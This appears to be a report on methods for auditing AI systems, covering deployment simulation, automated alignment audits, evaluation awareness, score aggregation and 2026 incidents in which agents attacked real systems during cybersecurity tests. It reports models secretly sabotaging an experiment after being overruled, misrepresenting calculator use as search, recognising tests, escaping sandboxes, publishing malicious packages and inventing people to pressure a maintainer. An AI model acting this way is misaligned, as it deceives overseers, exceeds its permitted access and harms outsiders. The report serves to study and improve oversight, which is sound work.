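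In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Their simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half after a release, and only cases where the two methods could be compared. The simulation's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed.

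The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix. The automated audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of the model that introduced it, although they established this only in hindsight.

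The method relies on ordinary sampling, so it has the same limits as the tests in the previous section. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. That wouldn't help if a new ability creates a new kind of failure. If the payment agent is the first version with access to a bank account, no earlier conversation will include a payment made without confirmation.

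Agents pose a further problem because the developer can't let an untested model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitating model a copy of the code from the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could not tell them apart. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these resources.

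Outsiders can run a less accurate version with public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

### Alignment audits by automated investigators

An alignment audit searches for situations in which a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Much of this work is now automated. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for such audits, in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

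To audit the payment agent with Petri, a researcher might start by writing a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, such as a bank whose confirmations sometimes fail to arrive. An "auditor" model turns the seed into a detailed scenario, then plays both the user and the bank's software while the agent works. If the agent behaves well, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A "judge" model scores the transcript for various kinds of misbehaviour, and people read the highest-scoring transcripts. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 ready-made seeds, and users can add their own.

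Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, concentrates on one behaviour, whereas Petri explores widely. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model studies a description of the behaviour, invents many scenarios that might bring it out, and acts them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each run from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of runs that score at least 7.

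A poor auditor can produce a falsely reassuring result. Gupta and colleagues found that scores could shift substantially depending on which model acted out the scenarios. *ANCHOR* (2026), a later tool for testing agents that work through a computer's command line, has its auditor play malicious users. Its developers found that existing auditors either refused this role or failed to bring out the harm, which made the tested models look safer than they were. The amount of computing also matters. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that when researchers used a Petri-based tool to re-create the steps of a 2026 incident, some steps took far more attempts than others.

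### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished models with nine of these habits from the unaltered model. The tenth habit was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed just as often. But Bloom had a description of each habit, which an auditor searching for an unknown failure would not have.

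Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set this harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then listed ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the success rate was 35.5%. Adding transcripts from Petri's standard seeds lowered it to 30.9%, partly because those seeds cover a fairly narrow set of situations. With the best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, the rate was 58.0%.

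Results varied widely around that average. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from examples. It isn't clear which of these two kinds of learned behaviour an accidental flaw would resemble.

Even at these success rates, a clean result is some evidence that a model has no flaw. If an audit finds 58% of flaws and never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule a pass lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. The 1,000 ordinary tests in the previous section lowered it only to 9.9%. But all 56 models had a planted flaw, so AuditBench can't measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. Because the investigator was allowed ten guesses, a successful audit could also include nine wrong ones that someone would have to check.

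In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions as controls. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts for the five models from some 700 seeds. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

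The automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts of the other two contained clear evidence, including written reasoning about a hidden goal of sabotage. But the tool's overall report omitted that evidence, and those two saboteurs' average scores were no higher than those of the harmless versions, which also misbehaved erratically. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

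The audit found sabotage even in models that rarely committed it in ordinary coding work, which is encouraging. But none of the three sabotaging models had been trained to hide from auditors, and Treutlein and colleagues did not try the audit on models that behave well whenever a situation looks like a test.

### Why a search doesn't give a frequency

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to place models in a fictional AI company where the agent's manager had overruled its objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. This is not an estimate of how often Gemini sabotages experiments in general, or even those it objects to, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for interesting failures and had refined the scenario partly by trying it on this model.

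A search of this kind measures how often a model fails in one situation that the searchers chose, which is the conditional rate from the first section. It doesn't measure how often that situation arises. Average scores across many seeds have the same problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that these averages depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". If someone adds 20 seeds about deception, the deception score will probably rise even though the model hasn't changed.

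Low scores need the same caution. Ten of the twelve models that Lynch and colleagues tested never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but each had only 20 runs. That result is compatible with a sabotage rate of up to 14% in this scenario, and a slightly different scenario might have led to sabotage more often.

An auditor can sometimes use logs to estimate how often the condition that triggers a failure occurs. If an alignment audit finds that the payment agent repeats the payment in a quarter of runs where no confirmation arrives, and logs show that confirmations fail once in 50,000 payments, the overall rate is about one in 200,000. For the most severe failures, the developer may not need a frequency, because one transcript in which the agent empties an account is reason enough to fix the fault before release.

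### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. That may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This problem matters most for severe failures, because auditors usually have to stage the situations in which they could occur.

Models can recognise most current tests when asked. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Often the format made the test recognisable, as with exam-style questions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning also discussed, unprompted, how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

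An audit could need far more runs to find a failure if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent fails 80% of the time in some situation when it doesn't recognise a test, never fails when it does, and recognises 95% of tests. It will fail in only 4% of test runs, so the auditor needs about 79 runs for a 96% chance of seeing a failure, compared with two if the agent never recognised tests. If the agent recognises every test, no number of runs will reveal the failure.

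A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs by Lynch and colleagues. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Twenty runs are too few to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior. A model might also misbehave because it takes the scenario for a game, in which case the audit would overstate the danger.

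Developers have tried to make the tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and revised the seeds by hand. Together, the two changes cut how often Claude models recognised that they were being tested by a median of 47%. But some models then misbehaved less, apparently because the opportunities had become so subtle that the models missed them. Dish, an add-on to Petri's third version, runs the test with the real instructions and software that the model is deployed with.

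Researchers measure progress mainly by what models write about being tested, so they could miss cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Newer models may do this, and Transluce found something similar when models adapted to the apparent identity of the user.

Deployment simulation avoids much of the problem, at least for chat. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. This is the most realistic method, but it can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000. To study those, auditors have to create unusual situations, which models can more easily recognise as tests.

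### Turning the methods into audit criteria

A principle audit could include any of these methods, but a criterion that a company could meet just by running Petri would be as weak as one it could meet just by doing some red teaming. The criteria should require results that show how thorough the search was and what it could have found.

| Method | What the audit could ask | What a good answer leaves open |
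|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from extremes | What is the worst elicitation probability expected at a year's volume of use, and from how many queries? | Failures with a sharp trigger that the queries missed |
| Importance sampling | What is the estimated rate for each severe failure, and how much does it change with rewording? | Long tasks; harms that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Sequential simulation | How likely is the failure on a fixed set of prompts, compared with the previous version? | The rate in real use |
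| Deployment simulation | What rates did the developer predict before release, and how close were they? | Failures rarer than the sample can show; effects of new abilities |
| Alignment audit | How many planted flaws did the same audit find, and how many sound models did it flag? | How often the discovered failures occur |

For any method that stages situations, the auditor should also ask how often a separate model can tell the test transcripts from real ones. If it often can, the auditor has reason to put less weight on a test that found no failures, although this would not prove that the tested model changed its behaviour.

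Some of these methods need access that not every auditor has. Importance sampling requires the model's weights, and the best form of deployment simulation requires private conversations. An outsider who can only send prompts could still use sequential simulation, Petri, or a replay of public conversations. The criteria should therefore include who did the work and what access they had.

Much of the checklist would remain. Tail estimation needs someone to name the failure and define what counts as a case of it, which the checklist's criteria would do. Alignment audits depend less on a list, but they still need seeds, which Anthropic recommends drawing from real incidents and other safety research. Documents would still be the best evidence of whether the company has a spending alarm, which versions it runs internally, and what it did about the failures the search found. Questions about privacy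 policies and version histories would hardly change.

The robustness section would change most. It would replace the single score for typos in benchmark questions with an entry for each severe failure, listing the method, its main assumption, and either the estimated rate or the smallest rate the method could have detected. When a search finds a new failure, such as the repeated payments, the developer can add the situation to the checklist as a scripted test. For the repeated payments, the test would withhold the bank confirmation, which takes very little effort once somebody knows to try it.

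## How criteria are combined into a score

An agent with a severe failure can still get a good grade, depending on how the audit combines scores. For example, a payment agent might empty an account when an auditor withholds a bank confirmation. If the audit averages its scores, high scores for privacy, transparency and fairness can offset this failure.

### Five rules and one example

Suppose an audit has n criteria, with scores s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 100 and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. Designers can choose among at least five rules:

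- Weighted mean: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ
- Weighted geometric mean: s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ
- Minimum: the lowest score
- Cap: the weighted mean, cut to a fixed ceiling if a critical criterion scores below some level
- Gate: a fail if any critical criterion misses its own pass mark, whatever the other scores are

A scoring rule is compensatory if a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The weighted mean is fully compensatory. With equal weights, for example, a point gained on one criterion cancels a point lost on any other. The minimum is not compensatory. Caps and gates block compensation only for criteria their designers call critical.

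The geometric mean is in between, and researchers describe it differently. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), which scores agents' readiness for release, says it allows "limited compensation". *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula and calls it non-compensatory. A zero on any criterion makes the whole score zero. When all scores are above zero, however, the logarithm of the geometric mean is the ordinary mean of the scores' logarithms, so with equal weights, doubling one score cancels out halving another. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) make a similar point about a wider family, the power means, which are as compensatory as the ordinary mean once the scores have been transformed.

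Suppose the payment agent's audit has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine score 95, and the tenth, handling failed transfers, scores 10 because the testers saw the repeated payments. The middle column of the table shows the result under each rule.

| Rule | Tests reveal the failure | Tests miss the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.5 | 95 |
| Geometric mean | 76 | 95 |
| Cap of 30 | 30 | 95 |
| Minimum | 10 | 95 |
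| Gate on the tenth criterion | Fail | Pass, with a mean of 95 |

With a pass mark of 70, the agent would pass under either kind of mean. The geometric mean is stricter, but it would still be about 60 even if the tenth score fell to 1.

In the last column, the testers used a simulated bank that always sends its confirmation. The agent handled every transfer correctly, so the tenth criterion also scored 95. The agent still has the same fault, but every rule now returns 95 because all ten scores are 95. A better rule can keep a detected failure from being averaged away, but it doesn't help when the tests miss the failure.

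### Scoring the evidence as well as the result

An audit can at least require enough evidence before it passes a system. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proposes gates for software that reads invoices and bank statements. A system passes only if its overall score is high enough and, for each critical kind of error, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is below a set limit. Passing a gate set at one error in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 independent tests without an error, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

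Such a gate would fail the payment agent after 200 clean transfers, but would still pass it after 2,995 clean transfers with the simulated bank.

Designers also have to decide what to do when a criterion has no result. If the auditor never tested failed transfers and drops that criterion, the mean of the other nine is 95. Counting the missing result as zero gives 85.5. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* is stricter for two of its dimensions, compliance and governance, where missing evidence can't count towards readiness. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, gives no weight to scores that have no meaning for the task and relies on the rest. That is sensible when a criterion really doesn't apply, but riskier when the company itself decides what applies, as it does when it ticks N/A in AI Verify.

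### Why no choice of weights solves the problem

Lonkar proves that giving the critical criterion more weight can't fully fix this problem. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the critical criterion has weight w < 1.

1. System A scores 0 on the critical criterion and 1 on everything else. Its weighted mean is 1 − w.
2. System B scores b on every criterion, where b is above 0 but below 1 − w. Its weighted mean is b.
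3. Since b is less than 1 − w, System A ranks above System B, although A failed the critical criterion completely and B did not.

If the weight is 0.1, System A scores 0.9 and beats a system that scores 0.8 on every criterion. Raising the weight to 0.6 lowers System A's score to 0.4, but it still beats a system that scores 0.35 on every criterion. The problem disappears only when the weight reaches 1, which removes the other criteria from the score.

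The proof doesn't apply directly to the geometric mean, because System A would score zero. But it works if System A's score on the critical criterion is slightly above zero. For example, if System A scores 0.1 on a critical criterion with weight 0.1, and 1 on the others, its geometric mean is 0.79, which beats a system that scores 0.75 on everything.

Lonkar concludes that combined scores should rank only systems that have already passed the gates. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging language models' advice in industrial plants, likewise gives no overall score to a system that fails a hard gate. It also recommends that the main report list every failed check.

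### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) uses averages to score nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores into an overall score.

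Anthropic ranked first with a C+ overall but got a D+ for existential safety. That domain is the most relevant of the six to rare catastrophes because it covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its controls on its own models and its safety research.

| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
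| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The grade points average 2.55, but the institute reports 2.66. Rounding explains the gap. The overall letters are evidently rounded down, since 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), and xAI got an F with 0.65 when a D- starts at 0.7. If the domain letters are rounded down too, Anthropic's true average could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.9. The other companies fit the same pattern, because all nine reported scores are higher than the average of the company's letters. (There is also a small slip in the report: OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table and a C+ in the text.)

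Anthropic's D+ for existential safety had little effect on its overall grade. If every reviewer had given it a zero in that category, its score would have fallen to about 2.4, still a C+.

Scoring each company by its weakest area would give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. However, this minimum score would no longer distinguish Meta, which scored 1.32 overall, from Mistral, which scored 0.33.

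Because reviewers choose their own weights, they can let a single grave problem decide the grade, as a gate would. Some evidently did something like this for current harms, where real incidents lowered the grades of companies with strong benchmark results. But their grades are then averaged, so if two reviewers give a company a B and a third gives it an F for a severe problem, the domain grade is a C. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't distinguish this C from a C that all three reviewers gave.

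The institute publishes the domain grades beside the overall ones, so nobody has to rely on the C+. But many people will see only a short version. The summary of AFP's report in Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) began with Anthropic's first place, then added that the industry as a whole fails to deal with existential threats.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its index relies mainly on public information that companies choose to release, and that it has to assume their official reports are true. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. When a company discloses little, reviewers can't easily tell whether its safety work is poor or merely unpublished. Companies so rarely disclose some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, that the index leaves them out. Safety culture is also hard to document.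 The institute warns that benchmark results should count as a floor, because many real harms don't appear in them.

### Caps on the total

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) addresses the averaging problem with a cap. Its tool reads the full record of an agent's task and gives ten scores, which it combines into a weighted mean. Security has a weight of only 8%, so an agent with a security score of zero and full marks elsewhere would get 92. To prevent this, the tool limits the total to 30 if the score for security, faithfulness to tool results or sticking to the expected steps is 29.9 or lower.

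The cap worked as intended on single tasks, where it stopped nine good scores from offsetting a bad one. GPT-5 scored 30 on both a jailbreak task and a task with malicious instructions hidden in an email. But Nag and colleagues then averaged the nine tasks, which let GPT-5's seven good results offset the two bad ones. It came second of five models with 80.6.

High scores can also offset low ones before the cap applies. The security score is itself a weighted mean of scores for six kinds of attack, with jailbreaks counting for 20%. An agent that falls for every jailbreak but resists every other attack therefore has a security score of 80, far above the level that triggers the cap, and loses 1.6 points from its total.

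A cap also depends on the reliability of the scores it is applied to. In the email task, the tool labelled Claude Sonnet 5 as having understood and obeyed the malicious instruction, yet gave it a total of 91. GPT-5 got 30 and the label "safe by incompetence", which means it avoided the attack only because it failed to understand the task. It isn't clear whether the labels or the scores are wrong. The tool also applied the label for obeying a malicious instruction in a trip-planning task that contained no attack. Each model ran each task once, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models under test.

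*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool for checking agents' records. Its total score is either the weighted mean or the lowest score for any criterion on a critical list, whichever is lower. For the payment agent, that gives 10 if failed transfers are on the list and about 86.5 if they aren't. AgentPex can also add one criterion to the list when it detects a bad outcome, such as a booking that the agent should have refused. This helps when the designers didn't foresee which criterion would matter, but only after something has detected the bad outcome.

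### Worst-case scores

Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard for the EU Code of Practice lets users switch between average and worst-case scores. The worst-case view gives each test item the model's lowest score across four altered versions and an invented workplace scenario. This lowered the scores of the 18 models by 14 to 37 points. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72, but their worst-case scores were 50 and 36.

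Random failures account for part of any such drop. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time at random, whatever the wording. Its average score is 95, but the chance that it gets all five versions of an item right is 0.95^5, so its worst-case score is about 77. With ten versions, the score would be about 60. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when every model is tested on the same number of versions. A large drop may also reflect general inconsistency rather than one dangerous weakness.

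The dashboard also averages these lowest scores across all the items. A model that always refuses 99 dangerous requests and always helps with the hundredth would have a worst-case score of 99.

### Keeping safety out of the average

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left safety out of their overall score. They tested 15 models as agents on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, measuring whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with altered conditions, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids harm. The overall score averages the first three. They report safety separately because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look good in an average.

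Their separate safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, however. It is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The agent in their own example gets 1 − (0.01 × 1), or 0.99. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also gets 0.99. Anyone who wants to tell them apart has to look at the two parts of the formula, which Rabanser and colleagues also report, along with a count of violations at each severity.

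The most common violations in the customer-service tasks were wrong charges and refunds, and recent models committed far fewer violations than older ones. But there were too few tests to learn much about rare failures. The basic procedure ran each of 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. A failure that occurs at random once in 1,000 runs would have about a 12% chance of appearing at least once in those 130.

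### What gates cost

Requiring a system to pass every criterion keeps a high average from hiding a severe failure, but it can also reject many sound systems, because tests and graders sometimes fail systems that should pass. Suppose an audit has 40 independent criteria, and each wrongly fails a sound system 5% of the time. The chance that a sound system passes all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so about 87% of sound systems fail at least one.

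A failed audit would then be very weak evidence of a dangerous flaw. If one system in ten has such a flaw and the audit fails every flawed system, failing raises the probability that a system is flawed only from 10% to about 11%. Regulators who acted on every failed audit would block far more sound systems than dangerous ones, and they would soon come under pressure to grant exceptions.

Real criteria often rely on the same evidence, so their errors tend to coincide and the true figure would be lower than 87%. The auditor can also reduce the errors. For the audit to wrongly fail only 5% of sound systems, each of the 40 gates could fail no more than about one sound system in 780. Lenient pass marks would achieve this but let through more real flaws, so it is better to run more tests or check the grader's work.

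Lonkar also warns that 40 separate confidence bounds, each with 95% confidence, don't give 95% confidence that all 40 hold at once. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the gates. Each gate then needs about 6,700 clean tests, up from 2,995, to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

Fewer gates are usually better. With three gates that each have a 5% error rate, only 14% of sound systems fail. If the audit still catches every flawed system, a failed audit raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 44%.

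When a system fails a gate, its developer will probably ask for a second test. Retesting is fair if the criterion measures something common, such as average accuracy. It is dangerous for a rare failure, because an agent that empties an account once in 1,000 runs will almost certainly behave well in the next one. The auditor should instead read the record of the failed run. The failure should stand unless the grader made a mistake, however many later runs are clean.

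Very strict rules can also throw away useful information. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) compares ways of combining three ratings of an audit's quality into one grade. Measured against an idealised standard, the mean overrated the audit in 92.2% of the possible combinations of ratings, the minimum in 26.6%, and the product in 15.6%. But the product also underrated the audit in 34.4% of combinations, compared with 4.7% for the mean. The minimum gave the same grade to three kinds of audit, although only one of them provided any assurance in the worst case.

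A middle way is to model how the criteria depend on each other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos, 2026) uses a method called Logic Score of Preference, in which designers specify which criteria must hold together and which can replace each other. For the payment agent, a spending alarm and someone on call to answer it are both necessary, since neither is much use alone. But an hourly spending limit might replace human approval of each payment. A plain average treats both pairs the same way. Designers have to understand the system well enough to draw these distinctions, which is harder than assigning weights.

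### Who chooses the weights and the severity scale

Weighting domains equally is also a choice, and it can give individual indicators different weights. The AI Safety Index gives each domain a sixth of the total, but existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the existential safety indicator about controls on a company's own models would count for 1/24 of the total, and the information sharing indicator about publishing system prompts would count for 1/60.

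Two tools for testing agents differ even more. AgentAudit gives security 8% of the weight, while *AgentCanary* gives the most weight to whether the agent prevented a harmful outcome. Nag and colleagues give the most weight to the stages where an error spoils everything that follows, which makes sense for diagnosing why an agent failed. They describe their weights as defaults that still need testing against evidence.

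Weighting criteria by evidence can also mislead. Yarotskyi and colleagues build on a model that gives more weight to coding practices linked to frequent real-world vulnerabilities. This is a good way to reduce the total number of vulnerabilities, but a practice that prevents a rare disaster would get a low weight because the data contain few such cases.

Weights can also reverse a ranking. On Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, users can choose how much a model's general capability counts against it, on the reasoning that a more capable model could do more harm. The score is

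safety score^(1 − w) × (100 − capability score)^w

One model might score 80 for safety and 60 for capability, while a weaker model scores 60 and 20. When w is 0, capability doesn't count and the first model leads by 80 to 60. When w is 0.5, the second leads by 69 to 57. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only one won't know that the order depends on w.

On Rabanser and colleagues' severity scale, the worst violation counts four times as much as a minor one. If emptying a customer's account is 1,000 times as bad as a minor violation, the scale understates the difference by a factor of 250. A wider scale would fix this, but people may reasonably disagree about whether the ratio should be 1,000 or 100,000.

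Lonkar suggests expressing severity in money only where there is evidence for the amounts, and otherwise reporting how often errors of each severity occur. Severity must also depend on the use. A misread date is a moderate error in a search index but can be critical if it sets a legal filing deadline.

### The pressure to score well

A company that wants a better grade will usually start with the points that are easiest to gain. Under an equally weighted mean, the payment agent's developer gains as much from a five-point improvement in its privacy documents as from one in its handling of failed transfers, and the documents are probably easier to improve. Under the geometric mean, the first point added to the failed-transfer score of 10 raises the grade about nine times as much as a point added to a score of 95. Under the minimum, only the handling of failed transfers counts. The stricter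 rules therefore encourage the developer to work on the worst problem the audit has found.

The Future of Life Institute tells companies on its website how to raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its suggestions would take a lot of effort, such as that Anthropic restore its earlier commitments on pausing development. Others are much easier, such as that Z.ai publish a whistleblowing policy. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Answering helps reviewers and makes companies more open, but it doesn't change what any model does in an unusual situation.

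Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures, and the temptation is greatest when a gate makes a product's release depend on one result. If the gate always tests the payment agent by withholding the bank's confirmation, the developer can pass by writing a special rule for missing confirmations. The agent might still pay twice when a confirmation arrives late or for the wrong amount. An auditor who keeps the exact situations secret and changes them between audits is more likely to find such failures.

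## What audits missed in the 2026 incidents with AI agents

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and the institute then investigated their own cases and published what earlier checks had not covered. Their findings make it possible to trace a real failure through an audit's criteria, evidence, sampling and scoring.

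### The incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and the company added a fourth in September. All four occurred in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Each exercise required a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

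| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outsider's system, changed its settings and read one person's information |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Attacked the company, downloaded user data and deleted a user account |
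| Mythos 5 | The exercise led the model towards a real public software registry | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, also had an incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, after deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get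 malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also mentions incidents with models from Meta and Google.

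### How the cases came to light

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three cases within two days. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks either.

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the agent missed a batch from runs with internet access. That batch contained the fourth case, the January attack by the early version of Opus 4.6. Staff came across it in August while gathering files for METR, the independent evaluator.

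Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training records and logs from helper agents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. It found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four cases again is encouraging but weak evidence that no others exist. A search that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew what the four looked like.

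At AISI, an alert on 28 July showed data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself.

### Rare overall, common in the right situation

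Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved attacks on outsiders, or about one in 23,500. Seven such runs are known among the 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts probably came from situations where the failure could hardly occur, so neither figure measures how dangerous the models are.

AISI's exercise was closer to the triggering condition because it combined an open internet connection with a very hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that 21% rate, a tester would need only about 13 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. AISI's runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left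 accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

To study the behaviour more systematically, Anthropic re-created the situation on a simulated internet with its internal version of Petri, the automated auditing tool. The model could complete the task only by going outside the stated limits. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

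With a conditional rate of 82%, two runs would have had a 97% chance of exposing the failure. But Anthropic wrote this scenario after the incidents, when it knew which situation to create.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises of their own and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Model | Any severely harmful action, Anthropic | Attempted delivery of malicious code, AISI |
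|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | – | 0% |

Both experiments found a far higher failure rate for Mythos 5 than for the other models, but their rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ widely. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's experiment counted faking an identity alone as a failure, while AISI's figures cover only the final stage of an attack. The scenarios also differed. A conditional rate therefore means little unless the auditor states exactly what the condition was and what counted as a failure.

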